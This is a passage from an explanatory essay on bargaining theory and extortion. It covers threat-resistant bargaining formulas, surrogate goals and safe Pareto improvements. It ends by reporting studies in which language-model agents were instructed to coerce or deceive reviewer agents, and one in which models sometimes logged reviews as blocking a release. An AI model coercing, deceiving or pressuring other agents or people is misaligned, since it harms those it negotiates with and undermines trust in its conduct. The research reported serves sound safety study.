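In Yudkowsky's version, the responder also lowers the probability of accepting a little further as the demand gets greedier, so that the proposer's expected payoff keeps falling as the demand grows. One of Samin's readers had thought of accepting with a probability equal to the share on offer. That would make $5 the proposer's best offer too, but a $4 offer would succeed only 40% of the time, and even a fair offer would fail half the time.

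Samin applies the same rule to a game of Chicken. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and a crash costs each of them 100. If they toss a coin to decide who swerves, each can expect 2, which Samin takes as the fair value. Now suppose one driver has visibly committed to going straight. If the other swerves with probability *q*, the committed driver can expect:

5*q* − 100(1 − *q*) = 105*q* − 100

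This is less than 2 if *q* is below 102/105, or about 97.1%. Even if the other driver swerves 97% of the time, the committed driver averages only 1.85, which is less than the coin toss would have given.

The target still loses something by doing this. The value of the coin toss implies that a driver who swerves gets −1, while swerving 97% of the time and crashing otherwise averages about −4.

### What Bob would need to know

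The driver can yield so often because a crash is terrible for the committed driver too. Alice risks much less. Suppose she has posted her bond and demands $1,000, and Bob pays with probability *q*. She can expect:

$11,000 × *q* + $9,500 × (1 − *q*) = $9,500 + $1,500 × *q*

To keep this below the $10,000 she would have had by leaving him alone, Bob must pay less than a third of the time. When he doesn't pay, she presses the button, so he averages about $3,000, compared with $9,000 if he always paid. This is a good policy for him if Alice learns of it before she visits the escrow agent, but if she has already been there, it costs him about $6,000 on average.

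Bob can follow this rule without knowing whether Alice posted a bond, but he does need to know her fair share. Alice ends up with the same amounts of money whether she bargains with her spare machine or with the button. If $1,000 is a fair price for a machine, he should pay it every time. He pays every time if Alice is entitled to $11,000, but only a third of the time if she is entitled to $10,000, and her entitlement depends on whether she is selling him something or sparing him something. Her fair share is therefore itself a baseline. If Alice could persuade Bob that it should reflect the bargaining power her bond gave her, she could demand $4,750 and he would pay every time.

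Bob also needs to know what Alice wants. Once she values his losses at 6 cents on the dollar, pressing the button is worth $10,100 to her even if he never pays, so no probability of paying can bring her payoff below $10,000. Bob could use her old preferences in the calculation instead, but only if he knew them. Samin advises someone who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs to refuse.

The rule is also harder to apply when the proposer can try again. Someone dividing $10 could open with $1 and raise the offer after each refusal. The responder might resolve never to accept an unfair offer after refusing one. Samin points out that a proposer could then offer $1, succeed about half the time and otherwise fall back on an even split, for an average of about $7. He suggests refusing the opening offer, explaining the rule and starting again. Another participant replied that people sometimes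 have honest reasons for raising an offer, such as discovering that their alternatives are worse than they thought. The responder can't always distinguish them from people testing the rule.

### The CoCo value

An arbitrator could instead settle the whole negotiation with a formula that takes into account everything each side could do. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, propose one for two parties who can pay each other money. They call the result the CoCo value, short for "cooperative-competitive". To calculate it, the arbitrator first finds the largest total the parties could earn together, then imagines a contest in which each tries to finish as far ahead of the other as possible.

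A party's CoCo value = (largest joint total + that party's lead in the contest)/2

Their example has two hot-dog sellers, whom we can call Erin and Frank. Each chooses between an airport with 40 customers and a beach with 100, and they share the customers if they choose the same place. Erin makes $1 per hot dog and Frank makes $2.

| | Frank at the airport | Frank at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Erin at the airport | Erin $20, Frank $40 | Erin $40, Frank $200 |
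| Erin at the beach | Erin $100, Frank $80 | Erin $50, Frank $100 |

They earn the most together, $240, when Erin goes to the airport and Frank to the beach. In the imagined contest both go to the beach, and Erin finishes $50 behind. Her CoCo value is therefore ($240 − $50)/2, or $95, and Frank's is $145. They carry out the $240 plan, and Frank pays Erin $55.

Suppose Erin then buys a stink bomb that would cost Frank $60 in sales wherever he went and would cost her nothing to set off. Her lead in the contest improves by $60, so her CoCo value rises by $30, even though she never has to use the bomb. Alice's button works the same way. The largest total is $20,000 and pressing puts her $9,500 ahead, so her CoCo value is $14,750, the same amount she got in Nash's variable-threat model. Kalai and Kalai note that the main variable-threat solutions all agree when the parties can transfer money freely.

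The pseudonymous writer Diffractor complains in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that Kalai and Kalai's formula gives everyone a reason to invent nastier ways of hurting people, if only to get better terms. The formula follows from six axioms, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Diffractor would drop the axiom that a party never loses by gaining an extra option. If someone's car came without a steering wheel, a sensible oncoming driver would swerve for her. Once she has a wheel, the other driver can insist that she take turns swerving, so the extra option makes her worse off. Similarly, Bob might reasonably pay someone who couldn't help burning his money, but refuse to pay someone who could choose not to.

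Kalai and Kalai defend the axiom with the example of two neighbours who share a lawn. If one waters it, that neighbour gets a benefit of 1 and the other gets 5. The CoCo value is 3 each, so whoever doesn't water pays the other 2. Suppose one neighbour's sprinkler breaks. The other could still water the lawn for her own sake, which would give her 1 and him 5. If an arbitrator accepted that outcome, each neighbour would have a reason to break their own sprinkler first. The axiom therefore discourages people from destroying their own options, which is similar to what Alice does when she posts a bond.

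They also concede that the payoffs don't determine what is fair. If one neighbour owned the lawn and the other just enjoyed looking at it, the owner's demand for payment might seem unreasonable, even though the payoffs would be the same.

### Using a fallback that each side would choose anyway

The CoCo value is also an equal split of the gains from agreement, measured from what each side has said it will do if the talks fail. Diffractor finds that starting point suspicious. Alice says she will press the button only because she expects Bob to make a deal. If their talks sometimes failed, she would wish she had chosen something else.

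Diffractor suggests starting from an outcome in which each side does the best it can for itself, given what the other is doing. With no bond or grudge, Alice's best action is to leave the button alone, so Bob would owe her nothing. The starting outcome is a correlated equilibrium, in which the parties may also follow a shared signal, as drivers follow a traffic light, and none of them gains by ignoring it. A game can have many such equilibria, and Diffractor knows of no principled way to choose one. It is also unclear how to extend the method to three or more parties, because what one group can earn depends on whether everyone else is cooperating or fighting.

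Abram Demski, who works on decision theory, objected in a comment on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*. He thinks Diffractor dismisses Alice's threat by asking what she would want to do once the talks had failed. An agent that follows a logical decision theory would instead ask which policy does best, and "press the button if Bob refuses" is a policy it can choose. If that policy gets Alice the most money, she should adopt it and be prepared to carry it out, so the CoCo value doesn't rest on an absurd hypothetical.

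Demski adds that an equilibrium fallback gives agents an extra incentive to change their preferences before they bargain. Alice's 6 cents, for example, would make the harm the fallback. He doesn't think this argument is very strong, because he doubts that the CoCo value makes people honest about their preferences either.

His main objection seems right about what Alice could rationally do, but it doesn't follow that Bob should reward her for it. Bob can also choose a policy in advance, and if he is known to use a formula that gives her nothing for the button, she gains nothing by intending to press it. They are then back to competing over whose policy the other adapts to.

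Another suggestion in the same discussion was to use whatever really happens when talks break down as the baseline. That is hard to observe if the parties always reach agreement, so one would have to assume that some negotiations fail and learn from those.

### Building the ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed another formula, the ROSE value (short for "random-order surplus extraction"), which doesn't use the contest. One works out what each party would get if it moved first and the other responded selfishly, with both free to pay each other to do something else, and then averages over the possible orders.

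Suppose Erin moves first and goes to the beach. Frank's best selfish response is to go to the beach too and make $100. But if he went to the airport, they would make $180 between them, $100 for her and $80 for him. So she pays him $20 to go to the airport, which leaves him with $100 and her with $80. She can't do better by starting at the airport, where she would get $40.

Frank now points out that they could make $240 by swapping places. He guarantees Erin her $80 and keeps the remaining $160.

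If Frank moves first, he goes to the beach. Erin would make $50 by following him, so he pays her $10 to go to the airport, where she makes $40. He keeps $190. Together they are already earning the full $240, so she has no better plan to suggest.

| | Erin | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Erin moves first | $80 | $160 |
| Frank moves first | $50 | $190 |
| ROSE value (the average) | $65 | $175 |
| CoCo value | $95 | $145 |

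Erin gets less under the ROSE value than the $95 she gets under the CoCo formula, although that $95 didn't depend on any threat, because both sellers would go to the beach out of ordinary self-interest. So the ROSE value does more than remove the threats from the CoCo value.

Now suppose Erin has the stink bomb again. If she sets it off, Frank makes $60 less whatever he does, so she can satisfy him with $60 less. But they also have $60 less to share, so the most she can extract is still $80. When Frank moves first, the bomb earns her nothing by itself, so he still only has to leave her $50. Her ROSE value therefore stays at $65.

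Diffractor proves this for any number of parties and any amount of damage, as long as a party loses nothing by using the weapon and the weapon does the same harm whatever the victim does. There is also a proof that each party gets at least as much as it could guarantee on its own.

When one party acts and the other can only pay, Diffractor shows that just one solution satisfies five conditions, one of which is that free weapons make no difference. Under that solution, the party who acts gets exactly what its best selfish action would have brought. In the button example, Alice is the party who acts. Her best selfish action is to leave the button alone, so she keeps $10,000 and Bob pays nothing.

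### What the ROSE value doesn't resist

The proof doesn't cover weapons that harm the victim only if he responds in certain ways. Suppose Erin has a spray that ruins Frank's stock if he sets up next to her on the beach. When she moves first and goes there, he now prefers the airport, where he earns $80. She no longer has to pay him $20 to stay away, so she gets $100 and her ROSE value rises to $75. A more destructive spray wouldn't earn her any more, because he is already staying away. Diffractor concludes that conditional threats still benefit the threatener, but in proportion to what she gains from the victim's response, not to the damage threatened. If both sides became very good at making such threats, the result would be close to tossing a coin to decide who gets their way entirely.

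Alice can also still profit from changing her preferences. If each dollar Bob loses is worth 6 cents to her, he has to pay her about $94 to make sparing him as attractive as ruining him. That is far less than the $5,050 she could expect under Nash's solution, but she can raise the payment by choosing to hate him more. If each dollar he loses is worth 50 cents to her, he has to pay her $3,000.

The neighbours with the lawn show another weakness, which is that a player can gain by removing one of his own options. While both sprinklers work, the ROSE value is 3 each. If one neighbour breaks his own, the other's best selfish action is to water the lawn, so she gets 1 and he gets 5. He gains 2 at her expense, which is the kind of sabotage Kalai and Kalai's axiom rules out.

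### How much people spend on arms

Even if no formula makes shifting completely worthless, it still matters how much people will put into it. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, study two sides that claim the same piece of land. Each side also has its own undisputed land and labour. Before they negotiate, each turns part of its labour into guns and uses the rest to produce "butter". More guns give a side a better chance of winning all the disputed land in a war.

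Both sides would rather divide the land than fight, because an extra field is worth less to someone who already has many. The guns still affect the negotiation, since they determine what each side could expect from a war. Neither side can commit to staying unarmed. Both know in advance which of three rules they will use to divide the land. The first is the egalitarian solution, here called "split the surplus", which gives both sides equal gains. The second is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both of these rules use war as the disagreement point. The third is "equal sacrifice", under which each side gives up the same amount compared with its ideal payoff. A side's ideal payoff is what it would get if the other accepted the least it would take to avoid a war.

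When the two sides start out identical, they buy the most guns under the split-the-surplus rule, fewer under Kalai-Smorodinsky and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Each side gets half the land under every rule, so the guns are wasted, and both sides are best off under equal sacrifice.

Anbarci and colleagues explain the ranking by who bears the loss when one side buys a gun. Under split the surplus, the buyer gets all the benefit of its stronger position, while the lost butter reduces the surplus that both sides share. Under equal sacrifice, the lost butter lowers the buyer's own ideal payoff, and the gun helps the buyer only indirectly, by lowering the other side's ideal payoff. Anbarci and colleagues suggest that when diplomats or strike negotiators declare threats unacceptable, they may be helping maintain a norm that saves resources, even though everyone still arms.

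The ranking holds for sides that are similar enough. In simulations with very different sides, split the surplus and Kalai-Smorodinsky were never best for both, and sometimes no rule was. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2018), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, add Nash's solution and let the two sides trade if they avoid war. Nash's solution falls between the other two rules they study, split the surplus and equal sacrifice, in how strongly it rewards an extra gun. If trade brings only small gains, both sides arm under all three rules, and equal sacrifice is again the best. If trade brings large gains, at least one of the other two rules lets them live in peace without guns, but Nash's solution always leads to some arming.

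Equal sacrifice wouldn't help Bob against Alice. The three rules in the 2002 model differ because land becomes less valuable the more one has, but Alice and Bob value every dollar equally. Once she is bound to press the button, her ideal payoff is $20,000 and his is $10,500. If each sacrifices $5,250, she gets $14,750, the same as if they split the surplus.

### The baker's problem

The ROSE value protects Bob much better, but one of Diffractor's readers noticed that it would soon put a baker out of business. Once he has baked a loaf, he can give it to a customer or throw it away, and neither costs him anything, so a payment of one cent is enough to make him prefer the customer. That payment doesn't cover the $1 he spent on ingredients.

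Bob pays Alice nothing for the device for the same reason. Her $500 is gone, and entering the code costs her nothing. The next table shows what the target or customer would pay under each formula if the loaf is worth $3 to the customer.

| Situation | CoCo price | ROSE price |
|---|---|---|
| Alice can press the button | $4,750 | Nothing |
| Alice has installed the device | $5,000 | Nothing |
| Alice has a spare machine | $4,750 | Nothing |
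| The baker has baked a loaf | $1.50 | One cent |

Unlike the CoCo formula, which rewards both the baker and the extortionist, the ROSE formula rewards neither. Bob even gets the machine for free, because Alice would rather give it away than spend $500 to scrap it.

The reader's remedy was for the parties to talk before the baker bakes. He still has his $1 then and would rather keep it than bake for nothing, so the customer has to promise him $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want bread, she can agree to pay $1.01 whether or not she turns up, or $2.02 only if she does. The deal gets more complicated if she doesn't yet know how much she will want the bread.

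Negotiating early doesn't help Alice as it helps the baker. If she rang Bob before buying the device, her best selfish action would be to keep her $500, and the ROSE formula would give her nothing for doing so. The baker has to spend money to make something the customer wants, whereas Bob is best off if Alice spends nothing. An agreement made before the investment can therefore pay honest sellers without paying extortionists.

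But many sellers have to invest before they know who their customers will be. A locksmith who bought $500 worth of tools last year couldn't have called Bob before buying them, because Bob's safe hadn't jammed yet. Bob could pay him what they would have agreed on then, but he would first need to know whether his visitor had spent the $500 on tools or on a device.

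## Limiting the damage without identifying a baseline

If Bob can't tell a locksmith from an extortionist, he will sometimes turn down the wrong visitor and lose $10,000. He could accept these mistakes and try to reduce what each one costs him.

Unless Alice is hostile, she threatens to burn Bob's money only because he minds, and she could just as well threaten anything else he minded equally. Suppose Bob hands his negotiations to an AI agent and picks something worthless to him, such as $490 of Alice's own banknotes. He has the agent treat the burning of those notes as seriously as the loss of his $10,000. Protecting the notes is then a surrogate goal, which an agent adopts so that others threaten it instead of what the agent originally cares about.

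Suppose the agent gives in to 80% of threats of either kind, and Alice carries out every threat that fails.

| Alice threatens to burn | If the agent pays | If it refuses | Alice's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's $10,000 | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 | Alice $9,500, Bob nothing | $10,700 | $7,200 |
| $490 of her own notes | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 | Alice $9,510, Bob $10,000 | $10,702 | $9,200 |

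Alice does slightly better by threatening to burn her own notes, because burning them costs her $10 less. Bob is $2,000 better off on average, because he no longer loses money when a threat fails. But he still pays four times out of five, so the surrogate goal does nothing to stop extortion.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann first published the idea in 2017. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of someone who fears death threats and comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres don't occur naturally, so the new goal won't distract her from her other goals. Baumann concedes that people can't easily change their goals like this and expects the method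 to suit AI systems better.

An agent whose surrogate goal is always active doesn't have to classify proposals as threats or offers. Alice could rig a device to burn her own notes at midnight and offer to stop it for $1,000. The agent would respond the same way it would to a device in Bob's safe, whether or not it thought she was making a threat.

The surrogate goal doesn't help against an Alice who has always enjoyed Bob's losses, since burning her own notes would give her no satisfaction. It also comes too late if she has already posted a bond committing her to burn Bob's money or planted the device in his safe. She has to know about the surrogate goal before she starts preparing.

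### Choosing the substitute

Baumann argues that a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive. If the substitute were much easier to threaten, more people would threaten Bob. If the change left threateners worse off, they might punish him for it, and they would target his real money.

Bob may not know what each threat would cost Alice. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann notes that she may then still prefer to threaten the original goal. Bob can make that less likely by choosing a substitute that is cheaper to threaten, but this weakens his bargaining position. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) analyses this cost with Nash's bargaining solution. Let *T* be the harm to the target if the threatener goes ahead, *C* her cost of doing so, and α the threat's credibility on a scale from 0 to 1. The payment is then:

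*R* = α(*T* − *C*)/2

For Alice's button and a fully credible threat, this gives the familiar $4,750. Each $100 Bob takes off the cost of the threat adds $50 to the payment. The paper describes its choice of disagreement point as debatable.

Alice also has to believe that the agent cares about her banknotes. People usually infer what others value from their actions, so an agent that never spends anything to protect the notes will look indifferent to them. But spending money to protect them wastes Bob's resources. Baumann hopes that AI developers can avoid this conflict by making their systems' goals visible to everyone.

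Another way to avoid waste is a dormant surrogate goal, which takes effect only when someone makes a threat. The agent would then have to distinguish threats from trade, which Baumann admits is quite difficult. If Alice rigged a device to burn her own notes and posed as a helpful stranger, the agent might see no threat and ignore her. She would do better to rig Bob's safe. A dormant goal could redirect open threats from Bob's money to the notes but leave disguised threats aimed at the money.

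### Improvements that work for any strategy

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni and colleagues give a formal definition in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). Let *p* be the list of strategies that the parties would originally use, and let *f* turn it into a new list. Then *f* is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every *p* and every party *i*:

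Payoff to *i* under *f*(*p*) ≥ payoff to *i* under *p*

Because this holds for every *p*, the parties don't have to agree on which strategies are reasonable. Bob can believe he owes Alice nothing while she believes $1,000 is a fair price. Bargaining solutions such as Nash's, and the threat-resistant formulas, work only if both sides accept the same rule for dividing the gains. Here the parties need only agree on what to do if their talks fail, which they can do without deciding whether Alice is making a threat.

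DiGiovanni and colleagues construct such improvements through "renegotiation". Each party keeps its original strategy but adds a clause that replaces a destructive outcome with a better one if the other party has a matching clause. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs negotiate over a successor's values. One demands half the influence, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With the added clauses, they make the same demands, but if the talks fail, they fight for control without the device.

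Alice and Bob could choose a fallback that leaves each of them exactly as well off as they would be if they gave in completely. Bob would have $9,000 if he gave in, and Alice would have $10,000 if she dropped her demand. So if talks fail, she leaves the button alone and he gives $1,000 to a stranger. Both do better than if she had pressed it. They could use the same fallback for the spare machine, with Alice handing it over and Bob giving away $1,000 of what he earned. The payoffs are the same, so they don't need to know which case they are in.

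Parties can still disagree about which improvement to adopt. Alice might want the stranger's $1,000 for herself, which would create a new bargaining problem.

### Harsher original strategies

The improvement doesn't need a baseline for judging proposals, but it uses the original strategies *p* as a baseline of its own. The parties may change those strategies once they expect protection.

Without the fallback, Alice profits from threatening Bob only if he pays more than a third of the time. With it, a refusal costs her nothing, so any chance of payment makes a threat worthwhile. Bob ends up with $9,000 whether he pays or refuses, so he may as well refuse. If Alice therefore threatens everyone and Bob always refuses, he gives $1,000 to a stranger every time he meets Alice. Without the fallback, the same strategies would leave both worse off, Alice with $9,500 and Bob with nothing. But Bob's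 reputation for refusing might then have kept her from threatening him at all.

The researcher Vojtech Kovarik's main objection to surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements was that they work fully as intended only if everyone otherwise behaves as though such arrangements didn't exist. In his example, bandits who demand goods from caravans agree to come unarmed, and the caravans agree to respond as if the bandits were armed.

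| | Caravan gives in | Caravan resists |
|---|---|---|
| Armed bandits | 3 | −2 |
| Unarmed bandits | 4 | 9 |

Given the caravan's payoffs, a merchant does better by telling his caravans to resist once more than half the bandits come unarmed. Even if no merchant decides to cheat, those whose caravans happen to resist will prosper, and others may copy them. The bandits eventually give up, which suits the merchants. But Kovarik also considers rangers who keep the forest free of monsters and live on what they collect from caravans. If the rangers leave too, both sides end up worse off than before the agreement.

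Oesterheld replied that he and others had known about this condition and that it isn't always unrealistic. An agent that modifies itself immediately will make all its later decisions with the surrogate goal in place. In a one-off negotiation, Alice and Bob could each sign a contract to pay a lawyer as if the substitute mattered. Bob's lawyer would then lose money whenever Alice burned her notes, so the lawyer would have reason to ignore Bob if he begged for a promise never to give in. Oesterheld acknowledged that Bob might hire a more aggressive lawyer in the first place.

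Another participant suggested that the caravans commit to whatever policy they would have chosen if all bandits were armed. Kovarik agreed that bandits could safely accept this, but he didn't see how anyone could make the commitment. A world in which nobody had thought of unarmed robbery might have had a very different history, and it isn't clear what the same merchant would have done in it. The counterfactual test has the same problem, since Alice has to work out how often Bob would have paid without a surrogate goal.

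### Two independence conditions

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda defines two conditions an agent might have to meet before others would accept an improvement with it. Participation independence requires the agent to make the same demands it would make if the other side didn't take part. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that the other side wouldn't take part.

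An agent can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Suppose it demands 60% of a resource whether or not the other side takes part, but it chose 60% because it expected protection. It would have demanded 50% if it had known that the other side wouldn't take part. If the other side stays out and demands 50%, the demands add up to 110% and the two come into real conflict.

Bob's agent could cause the same trouble. Suppose Bob expects Alice to threaten her own notes, so he has the agent pay only half the time, whichever threat she makes. Alice therefore loses nothing by switching to the notes. But if she has never heard of surrogate goals and threatens Bob's money, he averages $4,500 instead of the $7,200 he would have averaged if the agent still paid 80% of the time.

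The argument for participation independence is that, if it holds, taking part can't weaken the other side's bargaining position. The center finds the case for foreknowledge independence less clear and hasn't settled whether that condition is necessary. It notes, though, that the condition would at least stop a developer's attempt to reduce conflict from making conflict with non-participants more likely.

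As DiGiovanni warned, others may find it hard to verify what an agent would have demanded in a different situation. The center is exploring whether a developer could avoid the problem by giving an AI a surrogate goal and then delegating every bargaining decision to it. Others would then only have to verify that the AI had the goal.

### Why start from the default?

Oesterheld has pointed out a gap in the justification for his own proposal. Even if a surrogate goal improves on Bob's default policy, it doesn't follow that Bob should adopt it, because a third policy might be better still. Bob averages $7,200 under the default and $9,200 with the surrogate goal, but he would have $10,000 if he publicly bound himself never to pay and Alice then left him alone.

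One reply is to look for an improvement that works for any set of strategies, including a refusal to pay, as DiGiovanni and colleagues aim to do. If Bob binds himself to refuse and Alice threatens him anyway, he would still rather see her burn her own notes.

Oesterheld also discusses splitting the decision in two, so that Bob adopts the surrogate goal before considering other commitments. The order matters because an agent that already has the goal will dislike the burning of Alice's notes when it decides how stubborn to be. If Bob instead chooses the demands first, knowing that the goal will protect his money, he has little reason to be cautious. Baumann gives another reason for adopting the goal first, which is that threateners who punish Bob for a later commitment will already be aiming at the substitute.

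The center says surrogate goals "arguably" need to come before other commitments, and thinks this is more likely if foreknowledge independence is necessary. This advice is hard to follow, because hurrying to commit can also leave two parties with incompatible demands. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident, for example by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval, even in emergencies when nobody can give it.

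### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give surrogate goals to agents built on large language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a substitute that would be equally burdensome for the threatener. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the substitute version, it threatens to burn its own money instead.

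They tested four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired responses. The third had three steps, each in a separate conversation. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat. If it did, the model rewrote the threat as an ordinary one, then answered the rewritten version. The fourth added fine-tuning for the rewriting step.

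Because the conversations are separate, the model decides whether to give in without being told that it is protected. If it were told that the threatener would burn only its own money, it might refuse more often, like Kovarik's caravans.

The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in. They then calculated the mean squared difference between its probability of giving in to the substitute threat and its original probability of giving in to the ordinary one. A value of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about 3 percentage points. They also checked for side effects in 1,216 scenarios where someone might burn money but nobody was making a threat.

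| Method | How closely responses to substitute threats matched | Typical change where there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse than the others | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |

Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall because it had the fewest side effects and little or no effect on standard tests of ability. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some of those tests, apparently because it refused more questions. One exception was GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The fine-tuning results come only from GPT-3.5, which the researchers fine-tuned in April 2024, two years before the paper appeared.

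The researchers also had to adjust the models' starting behaviour. Some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the task trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on pineapple pizzas, as often as to real ones.

All the threats in the experiment are open. The three-step method would probably have trouble with a disguised one, because its first step has to recognise a surrogate threat. If the model mistook the threat for an offer of help, it would answer without rewriting the proposal, and the surrogate goal would have no effect.

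### How agents respond to open threats

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied whether language-model agents could persuade, deceive or coerce one another. In three of their five settings, one agent sought a reviewer agent's approval for something the reviewer had good reason to reject. For the coercion tests, they gave the first agent tools that could make the reviewer worse off or put a named person at risk of harm.

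Telling the first agent to coerce raised the approval rate by about 6 percentage points on average, compared with 19 for persuasion and 31 for deception. The coercion figure is low partly because one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused to coerce in 95% of its runs.

When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time and said it was irrelevant to their decision 77% of the time. When they approved one, they never gave the threat as their reason. Nearly all of these approvals came either at the reviewer's first reply or after the first agent had also argued its case, so the arguments, rather than the threats, may have persuaded the reviewers. Smith and colleagues also suggest that the arguments may have let reviewers give in without appearing to back down.

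Threats had a larger effect in the scheduling setting, where two agents negotiated a meeting time. An agent told to coerce got its preferred slot in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% normally, but 44.7% of runs ended without a deal. Smith and colleagues allowed fewer turns in the coercion runs, so this figure may be too high. Safe Pareto improvements are meant to reduce the damage from failures like these.

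The reviewers' ability to name open threats is weak evidence that they would notice a disguised one. Smith and colleagues caution that resisting overt pressure offers little assurance against deception, and someone who hides a threat's history is using both pressure and deception. The study's closest case to a disguised threat comes from the code-review setting, where Claude models rarely threatened anyone but sometimes logged the review as blocking a release, a step Smith and colleagues call at most ambiguously coercive.

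Other studies might miss disguised threats in their counts. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiation between language models, doesn't count neutral explanations of the game's rules as threatening language unless an agent uses them coercively. Zhou and colleagues make a similar exception in their traffic experiment.

No published experiment seems to test whether language models can recognise a threat disguised by shifting the baseline. Experimenters could send an agent the same polite offer to keep its account open, either from a sender who had scheduled the closure or from one who had only found out about it, and vary how much of the configuration log the agent saw. Smith and colleagues list a forthcoming paper by Karbing, Torr and Hammond, *How LLMs distinguish threats from offers*.
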